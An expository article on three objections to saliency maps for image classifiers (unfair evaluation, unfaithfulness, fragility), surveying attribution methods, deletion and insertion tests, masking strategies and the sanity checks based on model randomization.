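# Three objections to saliency maps (unfair evaluation, unfaithfulness, fragility) and the remedies that answer them

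## What a saliency map is and what its critics object to

A saliency map is a picture that explains one output of an image classifier by scoring how important each pixel of the input image was to that output. Bright pixels mark the parts of the image that the method used to make the map scored highest. Researchers use the maps to debug models, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that a map could show a doctor which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis. Critics object that researchers evaluate the maps unfairly, that the maps do not reflect the model, and that tiny changes to the input alter the maps.

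### From pixels to a class score and back

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives an image as an array of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Some layers then keep only the largest response in each small neighborhood. The top layers combine the remaining responses into one score per class, and a final function, the softmax, turns these class scores into probabilities that sum to one.

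A saliency map shows how important each pixel is to one class score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. An attribution method takes the model and the image and returns an attribution, which is a vector with one importance score for each input number. Arranged in the shape of the image, that vector is the saliency map. Each pixel in a color image has three entries, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude.

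The network does not determine what the importance scores should be. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that each input feature has an unknown score but there is only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Every method therefore makes its own assumption about what importance means.

### Six basic methods

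Write S(x) for the score of the chosen class on image x, and xᵢ for the i-th input number.

The gradient map consists of the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ. It is meant to find the pixels where the smallest change would move the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues justify it by analogy with a linear model, in which the weights show directly how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any image, and the derivatives are the weights of that function.

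Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. Its inventors wanted sharper maps, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues argue in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the product is better justified as an estimate of how much each feature contributed to the score.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs a defect that both of these share. Take their one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both methods give the input no importance at all, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Integrated Gradients instead averages the derivative along a straight line that starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "feature absent"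 (for images, usually a black picture):

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The method is meant to share out the whole change in score between baseline and image, and its attributions always sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

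*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient with an altered rule at every ReLU. If z is the unit's input on the forward pass and r is the signal that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass, the unit passes down r when both are positive, and zero otherwise. An ordinary gradient passes down r whenever z > 0. The extra condition is meant to give a cleaner picture of what raises the class score, but it also means, as Wang and colleagues note, that the map cannot identify features that count against the class.

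*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju et al., 2016) takes the gradient of the class score S with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, or channels, Aₖ, each of which preserves the rough layout of the image. The method weights each channel by wₖ, the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid. The map is ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), enlarged to the size of the image, and is meant to show coarsely which regions supported the class.

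Occlusion uses no derivatives. It covers a patch of the image and directly measures the resulting drop in the score, S(x) − S(x with the patch covered). Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square over their images and tracked the probability of the correct class. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped when the square hid the dog's face, and if a ball remained visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". The method is slow because the network must run once for every position of the square. The map also depends on the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues found that only larger patches brought out the main subject.

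### Two correct maps that disagree

A simple linear model shows why these methods can disagree. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with input (1, 4) and baseline (0, 0), so the output is 7. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient times input is (3, 4), which ranks the second higher. Integrated Gradients also gives (3, 4), because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. Occluding one feature at a time gives the same scores, because setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 4.

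Both rankings are correct. Someone who can raise one feature by one unit to increase the score should choose x₁, which adds 3, over x₂, which adds 1. Someone who wants to explain the score of 7 should point to x₂, which contributed 4 of it. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes how the score responds to a small change around the input. They call the other three global attributions because these describe how much each feature contributed relative to a baseline.

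"Global" and "local" have another common meaning, which causes much confusion. In *Robust Explainability* (2021), for instance, a global method explains the model as a whole and a local method explains a single decision. All six methods above are local in that sense, so the distinction that Ancona and colleagues draw is more useful for comparing saliency maps.

On a linear model, multiplying by the input turns a local attribution into a global one, and the choice between them matters little. However, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that for piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks, no saliency map can in general satisfy both a local and a global requirement. The local requirement is that the map stays the same while the input moves within one linear piece. The global requirement, a loose form of completeness,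 is that the output can be recovered from the map and the input together. A map cannot generally meet both because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, while a map has only D numbers.

Srinivas and Fleuret's example uses a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (10, 6) at the point (4, 4), a tie of (4, 4) at (2, 2), and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). All three points lie on the same linear piece, where the output responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂. The ranking flips because the line from the baseline to each point first crosses the other piece, which takes up a larger share of the line when the point is closer to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret call the result counter-intuitive, and it is for a reader who expects a local attribution, but at every point it is a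 correct account of how the output built up from zero.

Global attributions also depend on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only x₂ changes between (1, 0) and the input. Attributions also disagree outside toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but we can't tell how much from a low correlation alone.

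### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A person who looks at a photograph of a dog expects the map to highlight the dog, and will be satisfied if it does, whether or not the network relied on the dog. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye favors methods that match human expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely.

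Ancona and colleagues illustrate the danger of judging saliency maps by eye with a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion of single pixels did not. A viewer might prefer the Integrated Gradients map, since an empty middle is a sensible clue for a zero. Ancona and colleagues then blanked out pixels in the order that each map ranked them. The occlusion order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order changed it more. They interpret this to mean that occlusion better captures the effect of each pixel in isolation and Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many pixels together, a difference nobody could have learned by looking at the two maps.

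People also have trouble telling from a saliency map what a model relies on. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study with 50 participants and two models that classified captioned pictures. One model relied on the object in the picture and the other on the caption. Given saliency maps, only 52 percent of the participants could tell which was which, about what guessing would produce. The study is small and does not show whether the maps or their readers were at fault.

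### The three objections

The complaint about unfair evaluation starts from the lack of ground-truth attributions to check a map against. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out this lack in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* and call for fairer comparisons between methods. Researchers usually alter the pixels that a map ranks highest instead and see whether the network's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered image may look unnatural, so the score may fall simply because the network was not trained on images like it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, add that researchers should compare local and global attributions separately, since they capture different things.

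Other critics hold that some maps are unfaithful to the model, however good they look. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training data, and found some of them strikingly similar. They then concluded from randomization tests, which they called sanity checks, that certain popular methods produce maps that do not depend on what the model has learned. Such a map is useless for debugging the model, and visual inspection is a poor way to detect the problem.

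The fragility objection is that a saliency map can change noticeably when the input barely changes. If two images look the same to a person and receive nearly the same score, people expect nearly the same explanation. Yeh and colleagues argue that an explanation that shifts under minor variations gives grounds for distrust. An attacker may also be able to exploit these shifts, as Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated for gradient-based maps. Sarpong and Commey report that raw gradient maps are unstable in this way in practice.

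These objections often appear together, but none of them implies another. For example, a method that returns the same map for every image and every model, say a bright disc in the center, is perfectly stable but carries no information about any model. Yeh and colleagues show formally that the explanation least sensitive to the input is a constant one.

Faithfulness also does not guarantee stability. Let f(x) be the larger of 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. At (2.01, 2) the first expression is larger and the gradient is (3, 1). At (2, 2.01) the second is larger and the gradient is (1, 3). The output is 8.03 at both points, but changing each input by 0.01 swaps the two values in the map. Each map correctly describes how the output responds near its point. The instability comes from the function itself, whose gradient changes abruptly where x₁ = x₂. A real network has a great many of these abrupt changes,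 and a map that smoothed over them would be more stable but less accurate as a local attribution.

Unfair evaluation is a fault in the tests, not the maps. A badly designed comparison can rank an unfaithful map above a faithful and stable one, and a fair test would not make fragile maps more stable. Unfair evaluation still affects the debate over faithfulness, because nobody can observe faithfulness directly and researchers have to infer it from tests. A flawed test weakens the evidence that a map is unfaithful just as much as the evidence that it is faithful.

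One remedy is infidelity, a measure of faithfulness from Yeh and colleagues. It scores an attribution by how well it predicts the model's response to perturbations that the evaluator chooses to fit the context. The other is smoothing, which replaces a map with the average of the maps for many slightly altered copies of the input. Its best-known version is the one Smilkov and colleagues named SmoothGrad.

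## The objection that saliency maps are judged unfairly

Critics who call the evaluation of saliency maps unfair object to four practices. Researchers prefer maps that look good, and they score maps by overlap with regions that people have marked. They also test maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels, which creates images unlike anything in the network's training data. Finally, they rank maps meant to answer different questions on a single scale. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, concluded from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison. The four practices have different flaws, so fixing one may not fix the others.

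### Looks and marked regions

Adebayo and colleagues note that visual appeal often guided the development of saliency methods, but their comparison with an edge detector shows that a convincing appearance proves little.

Measuring overlap with marked regions seems more objective. In the pointing game, an annotator draws a box around the object, and a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box. A stricter version takes the map's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the object contains. It then divides the area these pixels share with the object by the total area the two cover together.

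Both scores are valid only if the network relied on the object. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the network recognized the car by the road, a faithful map highlights the road, and the overlap score counts this as an error. People consult maps partly to catch models that rely on the background, so the score is wrong in the cases where a map would be most useful.

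Even a highly accurate model can violate the assumption. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, describe a network that identifies baseball bats from the presence of a hitter and a glove. It can be right on most test images because the three usually appear together, yet a faithful saliency map would not highlight the bat. They argue that scoring maps by overlap conflates the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model.

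### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that needs no human annotation, so they measured how the network's output changes as pixels disappear. A deletion curve takes five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Record the probability that the network gives the class on the intact image.
3. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, run the network again and record the new probability.
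4. Repeat with the next batch of pixels until none remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and we remove a quarter of the pixels at a time. If it falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 with one map, the area is 0.25. If it falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 with another, the area is 0.575. The first map's area is smaller because it ranked the important pixels higher.

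An insertion curve instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in order of importance. A large area under this curve is good because the probability should recover early.

Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately chose different fills for the two curves. For insertion, they restored pixels onto a blurred canvas to reduce the effect of sharp outlines, because a classifier might label an oval region on plain gray as a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant fill, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring would remove too little.

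The two curves also favor different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real image and tests the network close to it, while insertion starts far from it. Sharp maps tend to do better on deletion, and spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion because they also restore secondary evidence. The paper recommends deletion, and its own method scores best on that benchmark.

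Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, had a similar advantage. It dims random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability that the network still gives the class. With a standard network, ResNet-50, it beat Grad-CAM on deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677). The improvement is real, but both tests closely resemble the procedure RISE uses to make its maps.

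### Images unlike the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to altered images applies to deletion curves. An image with holes in it may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. If so, the curve combines the effect of the unfamiliar input with that of the missing evidence.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, showed early on how much depends on the details of the evaluation. They tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on one small convolutional network, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes). They removed pixels by replacing them with either the average color of the dataset or a random color, and they tried removing the most important pixels first and the least important first. The score should fall quickly when the most important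 pixels go first and stay high for longer when the least important do.

The rankings changed with both the order in which pixels were replaced and the fill. With the most important pixels replaced first, gradient times input ranked first when the fill was the average color, and SHAP, which divides credit among features, ranked first when the fill was random. With the least important pixels replaced first, the rankings roughly reversed. Gradient times input came last, and the edge detector ranked near the top, although the edge detector's maps contain no information about the network.

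Tomsett and colleagues can explain part of this. An edge detector gives low scores to large blocks of flat color, so when the lowest-scoring regions are replaced first, filling such a block with an average color destroys little that the network could use. When the highest-scoring regions are replaced first, painting a whole edge in the average color changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible, so the supposedly removed evidence remains in the image.

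They also tested whether different images rank the saliency methods in the same order, using Krippendorff's alpha, which psychologists use to measure agreement among judges. Alpha is 1 if every image yields the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value they found was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the highest was 0.37. An average over thousands of images can therefore look precise but be a poor guide to which map is best for the next image.

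Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an example from one model, not as a general rule. Loercher's *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted the psychometric approach and proposed new metrics and a way to check their reliability.

### Filling the holes less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, traced much of the inconsistency to the shape of the holes left by deleted pixels. For example, a classifier might decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map ranks the object's pixels highest, so deletion leaves a blacked-out hole where the object was. One family of tests then trains a new network on the altered images. That network can use the hole's position to predict the class, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

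Rong and colleagues express this as an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Writing I for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines the test result. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, as with a black or gray fill.

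The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values, and it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given whole images.

Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the holes hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, weighting each direct neighbor 1/6 and each diagonal neighbor 1/12. Some of those neighbors may also be missing, so ROAD treats the averages as a system of equations and solves for all the missing pixels at once. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognize the averaging.

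Across eight attribution methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore concluded that evaluators can skip retraining and save about 99 percent of the computing time.

That is strong evidence that visible holes had distorted earlier rankings, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are right, since two tests can agree and be wrong in the same way. Averaging neighbors also has the same problem that led Petsiuk and colleagues to reject blurring for deletion. The surrounding pixels can reveal what the missing ones showed, so deleting pixels may not remove the evidence.

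### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

A medical study from September 2026 shows how much the result can depend on the fill. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen studied a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They used 116 of their 1,022 single-breast scans for testing. The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that cuts images into patches and uses attention weights to control how much each patch draws on the others.

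The study compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer Attention shows the final attention weights, and Attention Rollout combines the weights of all layers. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR add gradients of the class score to the attention weights. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies activations and gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

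Poolpol and colleagues hid patches in four ways. Black and white masking used values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of the test scans. A third strategy used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged and excluded the chosen patches from the computation inside the transformer. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for the five methods that explain a particular class, averaged over the three classes.

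| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, the methods score between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scores 0.355. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that none of the maps had found anything. Under attention masking, the same maps score between 0.336 and 0.417, far better than the 0.512 of a random order. (A second table in the paper puts GMAR at about 0.445 under attention masking, which is still better than random.)

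Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to out-of-distribution artifacts. All the black-masking scores are close to one third, which is what a classifier with the same output for every image would average across three classes. This is one sign that the network had stopped responding to the scans. But white masking was just as extreme, and it did separate the best two maps from a random order, so distance from the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

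The study's results support a narrower conclusion about rankings than the one it draws. It stresses that the order of the methods depends on the protocol, and Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout do trade places. For example, Gradient Attention Rollout is ahead over the first 30 percent of deletions (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM is ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). But the confidence intervals overlap in each case, so these swaps may be due to chance. The evidence for a gap between the maps and random order is much stronger.

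Attention masking is the most principled of the four strategies because it removes a patch without putting anything in its place. However, it only works for transformers, and a test that shows larger differences between methods does not necessarily rank them correctly. The study also covers only one task and a classifier with 57 percent accuracy. Poolpol and colleagues correctly reply that a faithful map should represent a mediocre model as accurately as a good one, but the methods could still rank differently on a stronger model.

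Their scans also confirm that judging maps by eye is unreliable. Most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion scores differed widely. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had nearly equal scores, but their maps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion.

### Different questions on one scale

The two remaining methods, Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout, are class-agnostic, meaning they produce the same map for every class. Their deletion scores under attention masking were 0.407 and 0.413, much worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336 (lower is better). But deletion tracks the probability of one class, and Grad-CAM had information about that class that the attention maps lacked.

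To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues built class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging each method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Grad-SAM's averaged maps scored best, at 0.403, barely ahead of Last-layer Attention. Part of the gradient-based methods' original lead therefore came from using class information. We can't say how large a part, because averaging is a crude way to make a map class-agnostic and may have damaged Grad-CAM in particular.

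The same problem affects local and global attributions, where the choice of test determines which of two correct maps scores better. In the earlier example, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 4), the gradient ranks x₁ first and gradient times input ranks x₂ first. Deleting x₁ first takes the output from 7 to 4 to 0. Deleting x₂ first takes it from 7 to 3 to 0, which gives a smaller area, so the gradient map scores worse. If we instead raise the top-ranked feature slightly, the gradient map scores better, because x₁ has the larger weight.

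Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, extend the point to the questions users ask. "Why husky?" is a different question from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" or "Why dog?". Fur texture, for example, may separate two breeds without helping to separate dogs from cats. Standard deletion tracks the probability of one class, so it tests only the first kind of question. Elisha and colleagues propose four more scores. The score for contrasts between two classes tracks the difference between their probabilities as the highlighted pixels are removed. The other three cover a class against its group, a whole group, and one group against another.

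Their experiments leave open how much this matters for choosing a method. On ResNet-50, the same method came first on all four new scores and on ordinary deletion, and the other four methods swapped places only with methods ranked next to them. Elisha and colleagues also found consistent trends whether they masked with black, blur or noise, whereas Poolpol and colleagues did not. But the conceptual argument does not depend on these rankings. A map that explains the label "dog" can fail to explain the label "husky", even if the method that produced it is the best available for both.

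### Tests with planted evidence

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by building a model whose reasoning they already know. Kim and colleagues did this with small black images containing up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They labeled the images by a rule, trained a network on them, and checked on new images that it followed the rule for every combination of objects. They counted a saliency map as a success if more than half of its total importance fell on the objects that the rule used.

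Two of the seven rules were simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". Most of the ten methods Kim and colleagues tested passed on average, although their scores fell as irrelevant objects filled the image. The other five rules combined objects. One used the letter if the small box was present and the large box if it was not. Average scores dropped for every method under these rules, and only one method, under one rule, succeeded on every type of image that they counted. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object no matter which rule the network followed. Photographs of baseball stadiums in the background made the results worse.

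This is more damaging than a bad deletion score, because no artificial fill is involved and the right answer is known. Still, the test assumes a particular view of what a map should show. The plain gradient failed even under the simple rules, but it may have been correctly showing where the score is sensitive. If a network looks for a box, brightening empty pixels could begin to form one and so change the score. Kim and colleagues' standard suits maps meant to show which objects produced the output, but not maps meant to show where a small change would matter.

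Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested saliency maps on full-size photographs. They altered a few training images so that the network learned a trojan, a hidden link between a trigger and a wrong answer. For example, a smiley-face patch made it answer "bullfrog" about 96 percent of the time. They then used 16 attribution methods to make maps of images containing such patches, and correlated each map with the patch's true outline. Most of the methods did little better, if at all, than an edge detector.

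Scoring the maps instead by their average pixel-by-pixel distance from the true outline gave different results. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one almost always scored worse than a blank map. The exception was a method from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper.

The blank map does well largely because the patch is small and the error is averaged over the whole image. The patch covers 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or about 8 percent, so a blank map is wrong by 1 on 8 percent of the pixels and its average error is 0.08. A map that marks the patch perfectly but has a faint haze of 0.1 everywhere else has a worse average error, 0.09, even though anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. Losing to the blank map is still a poor result, because a map could beat it by marking a single pixel of the patch and nothing else. The edge-detector comparison is more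 informative, but it also depends on the measure.

### Whether good scores help people

Many evaluators hope that mathematical metrics can replace user studies. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) tested whether they can, with 166 participants who were all graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, or LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses when parts of the image are hidden. For each of 12 image classes, participants studied three maps, estimated how accurate the network was on that class, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

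Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of seven metrics, including deletion, but Grad-CAM users learned the most. Their accuracy estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, against 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Participants did poorly with all three methods, getting 37 to 40 percent of the individual predictions wrong, when guessing would get 50 percent wrong. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups, so users' impressions would not have shown which maps helped.

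Kares and colleagues then checked whether people made better estimates from maps with better metric values. They did in two of the three groups when the metric was deletion or a score for overlap with marked objects. Other metrics showed the opposite relationship. In two groups, people estimated accuracy better from maps that changed more when the input changed slightly, the opposite of what Kares and colleagues expected.

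These associations are uncertain because each rests on only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences among participants but not among classes, so a few unusual classes could produce a significant result. Participants also saw Grad-CAM maps on top of the original photograph but Guided Backpropagation maps with no photograph behind them, which may have made Grad-CAM easier to read. Even a flawless study of this kind could not establish whether the maps are faithful, because a map can represent one decision accurately and still give people little help in predicting the next.

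### A stated claim and a test that matches it

A fair evaluation starts by stating what the map is supposed to show. If the claim is that small changes to certain pixels would move the score most, the evaluator should make small changes, which also keep the input close to a real image. If the claim is about contributions relative to a black baseline, replacing pixels with black is the right comparison in principle, but the evaluator has to consider whether the network still behaves sensibly on the result. If the map is supposed to show why the network chose one breed over another, the evaluator should test the difference between the two scores. If a hospital wants maps that help doctors catch mistakes, it should measure how many mistakes the doctors catch.

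Researchers can also test saliency maps against marked regions, provided they have independent evidence that the model uses those regions, which Kim and colleagues obtained by controlling the training data. The usual overlap score is unfair because it is computed without such evidence.

A test that matches the claim may still not work. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics and examining why their scores vary, and simple baselines are an easy safeguard. In the breast MRI study, the random order revealed the problem with the black-masking test. Without it, scores around 0.35 would have made five methods seem about equally good.

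## The objection that saliency maps do not reflect the model

Deletion tests alter the image while keeping the model fixed. Adebayo and colleagues instead destroyed some of what the model had learned and compared its saliency maps for the same image before and after. Their tests need neither damaged images nor a correct map for comparison. The maps from some popular methods barely changed, which is the main evidence that a saliency map can look convincing without reflecting the model.

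### Why the map should change with the model

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognize anything, so a saliency map that looks the same afterwards contains no information about what the weights had encoded.

The gradient map of a linear model changes when its weights change, as we would want. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the map is (3, 1). If random weights turn the function into −2x₁ + 5x₂, the map becomes (−2, 5). An edge detector gives the same picture before and after the weights change.

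The argument also applies to training labels. Adebayo and colleagues imagine randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans and training a new network on the relabeled scans. If the new network's maps are the same as the original network's, the original maps did not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

A failed test shows only that the map does not depend on whatever the experimenter changed. A map that stays the same when the top layer gets new weights may still depend on the layers below. Even a map that stays the same when every weight is replaced may reflect the architecture, which can extract useful features without training. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the main study, cites an experiment in which a classifier using features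 from an untrained convolutional network got only 2 percent of handwritten digits wrong. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map could reveal something about the architecture, but they would use such a map only where the architecture is all that matters.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test has two versions. In cascading randomization, the experimenter replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the top, and makes a new map after each step until no trained weights remain. This shows how much of the model can be randomized before the map changes. In independent randomization, the experimenter randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, to find which layers the map depends on.

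Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps of one block each. They also tested two smaller networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The convolutional network classified 99.2 percent of new digits correctly, and the network without convolutions classified 98.7 percent correctly. They trained versions of both on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same findings.

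For its label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training images. Since those labels were unrelated to the images, the network could only memorize them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The paper then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

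The label test complements the weight test because the altered network has been trained, so its weights are not noise. But an unchanged map is weaker evidence against a saliency method in this test than in the weight test because, as a reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out, the features that help a network classify an image could also help it memorize the image. The reviewer still agreed that one would hope to see a difference between the maps.

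### Measuring how much a map has changed

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order from most negative to most positive.
- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps.
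- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

The two rank correlations can give opposite answers. Take a four-pixel image (0, 0, 4, 8) and a network whose gradient is 1 at every pixel, so that gradient times input gives (0, 0, 4, 8). Now suppose that randomization makes each derivative +1 or −1 at random. The black pixels still get zero, and only the signs of the other two can change. There are four equally likely outcomes:

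| New map | Correlation of absolute values | Correlation of signed values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 4, 8) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, −4, 8) | 1 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 4, −8) | 1 | −1/3 |
| (0, 0, −4, −8) | 1 | −1 |

The absolute values never change, but the signed correlation averages zero. The map would therefore look the same if displayed as bright and dark pixels, but using different colors for positive and negative scores would show those colors scrambled inside an unchanged outline.

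To check what low similarity looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four similarity measures were within 0.002 of zero, so they don't give high values to everything. But the comparison with noise doesn't show how similar two maps would be merely because both contain traces of the same photograph.

Cosine similarity can also mislead, because it stays high when all scores are positive and vary little. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but opposite rankings. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical-image classifier that produces an explanation as part of its own computation. After full randomization, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, which by itself would suggest a clear failure. But the rank correlation between the two maps was negative, and their top tenths overlapped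 by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

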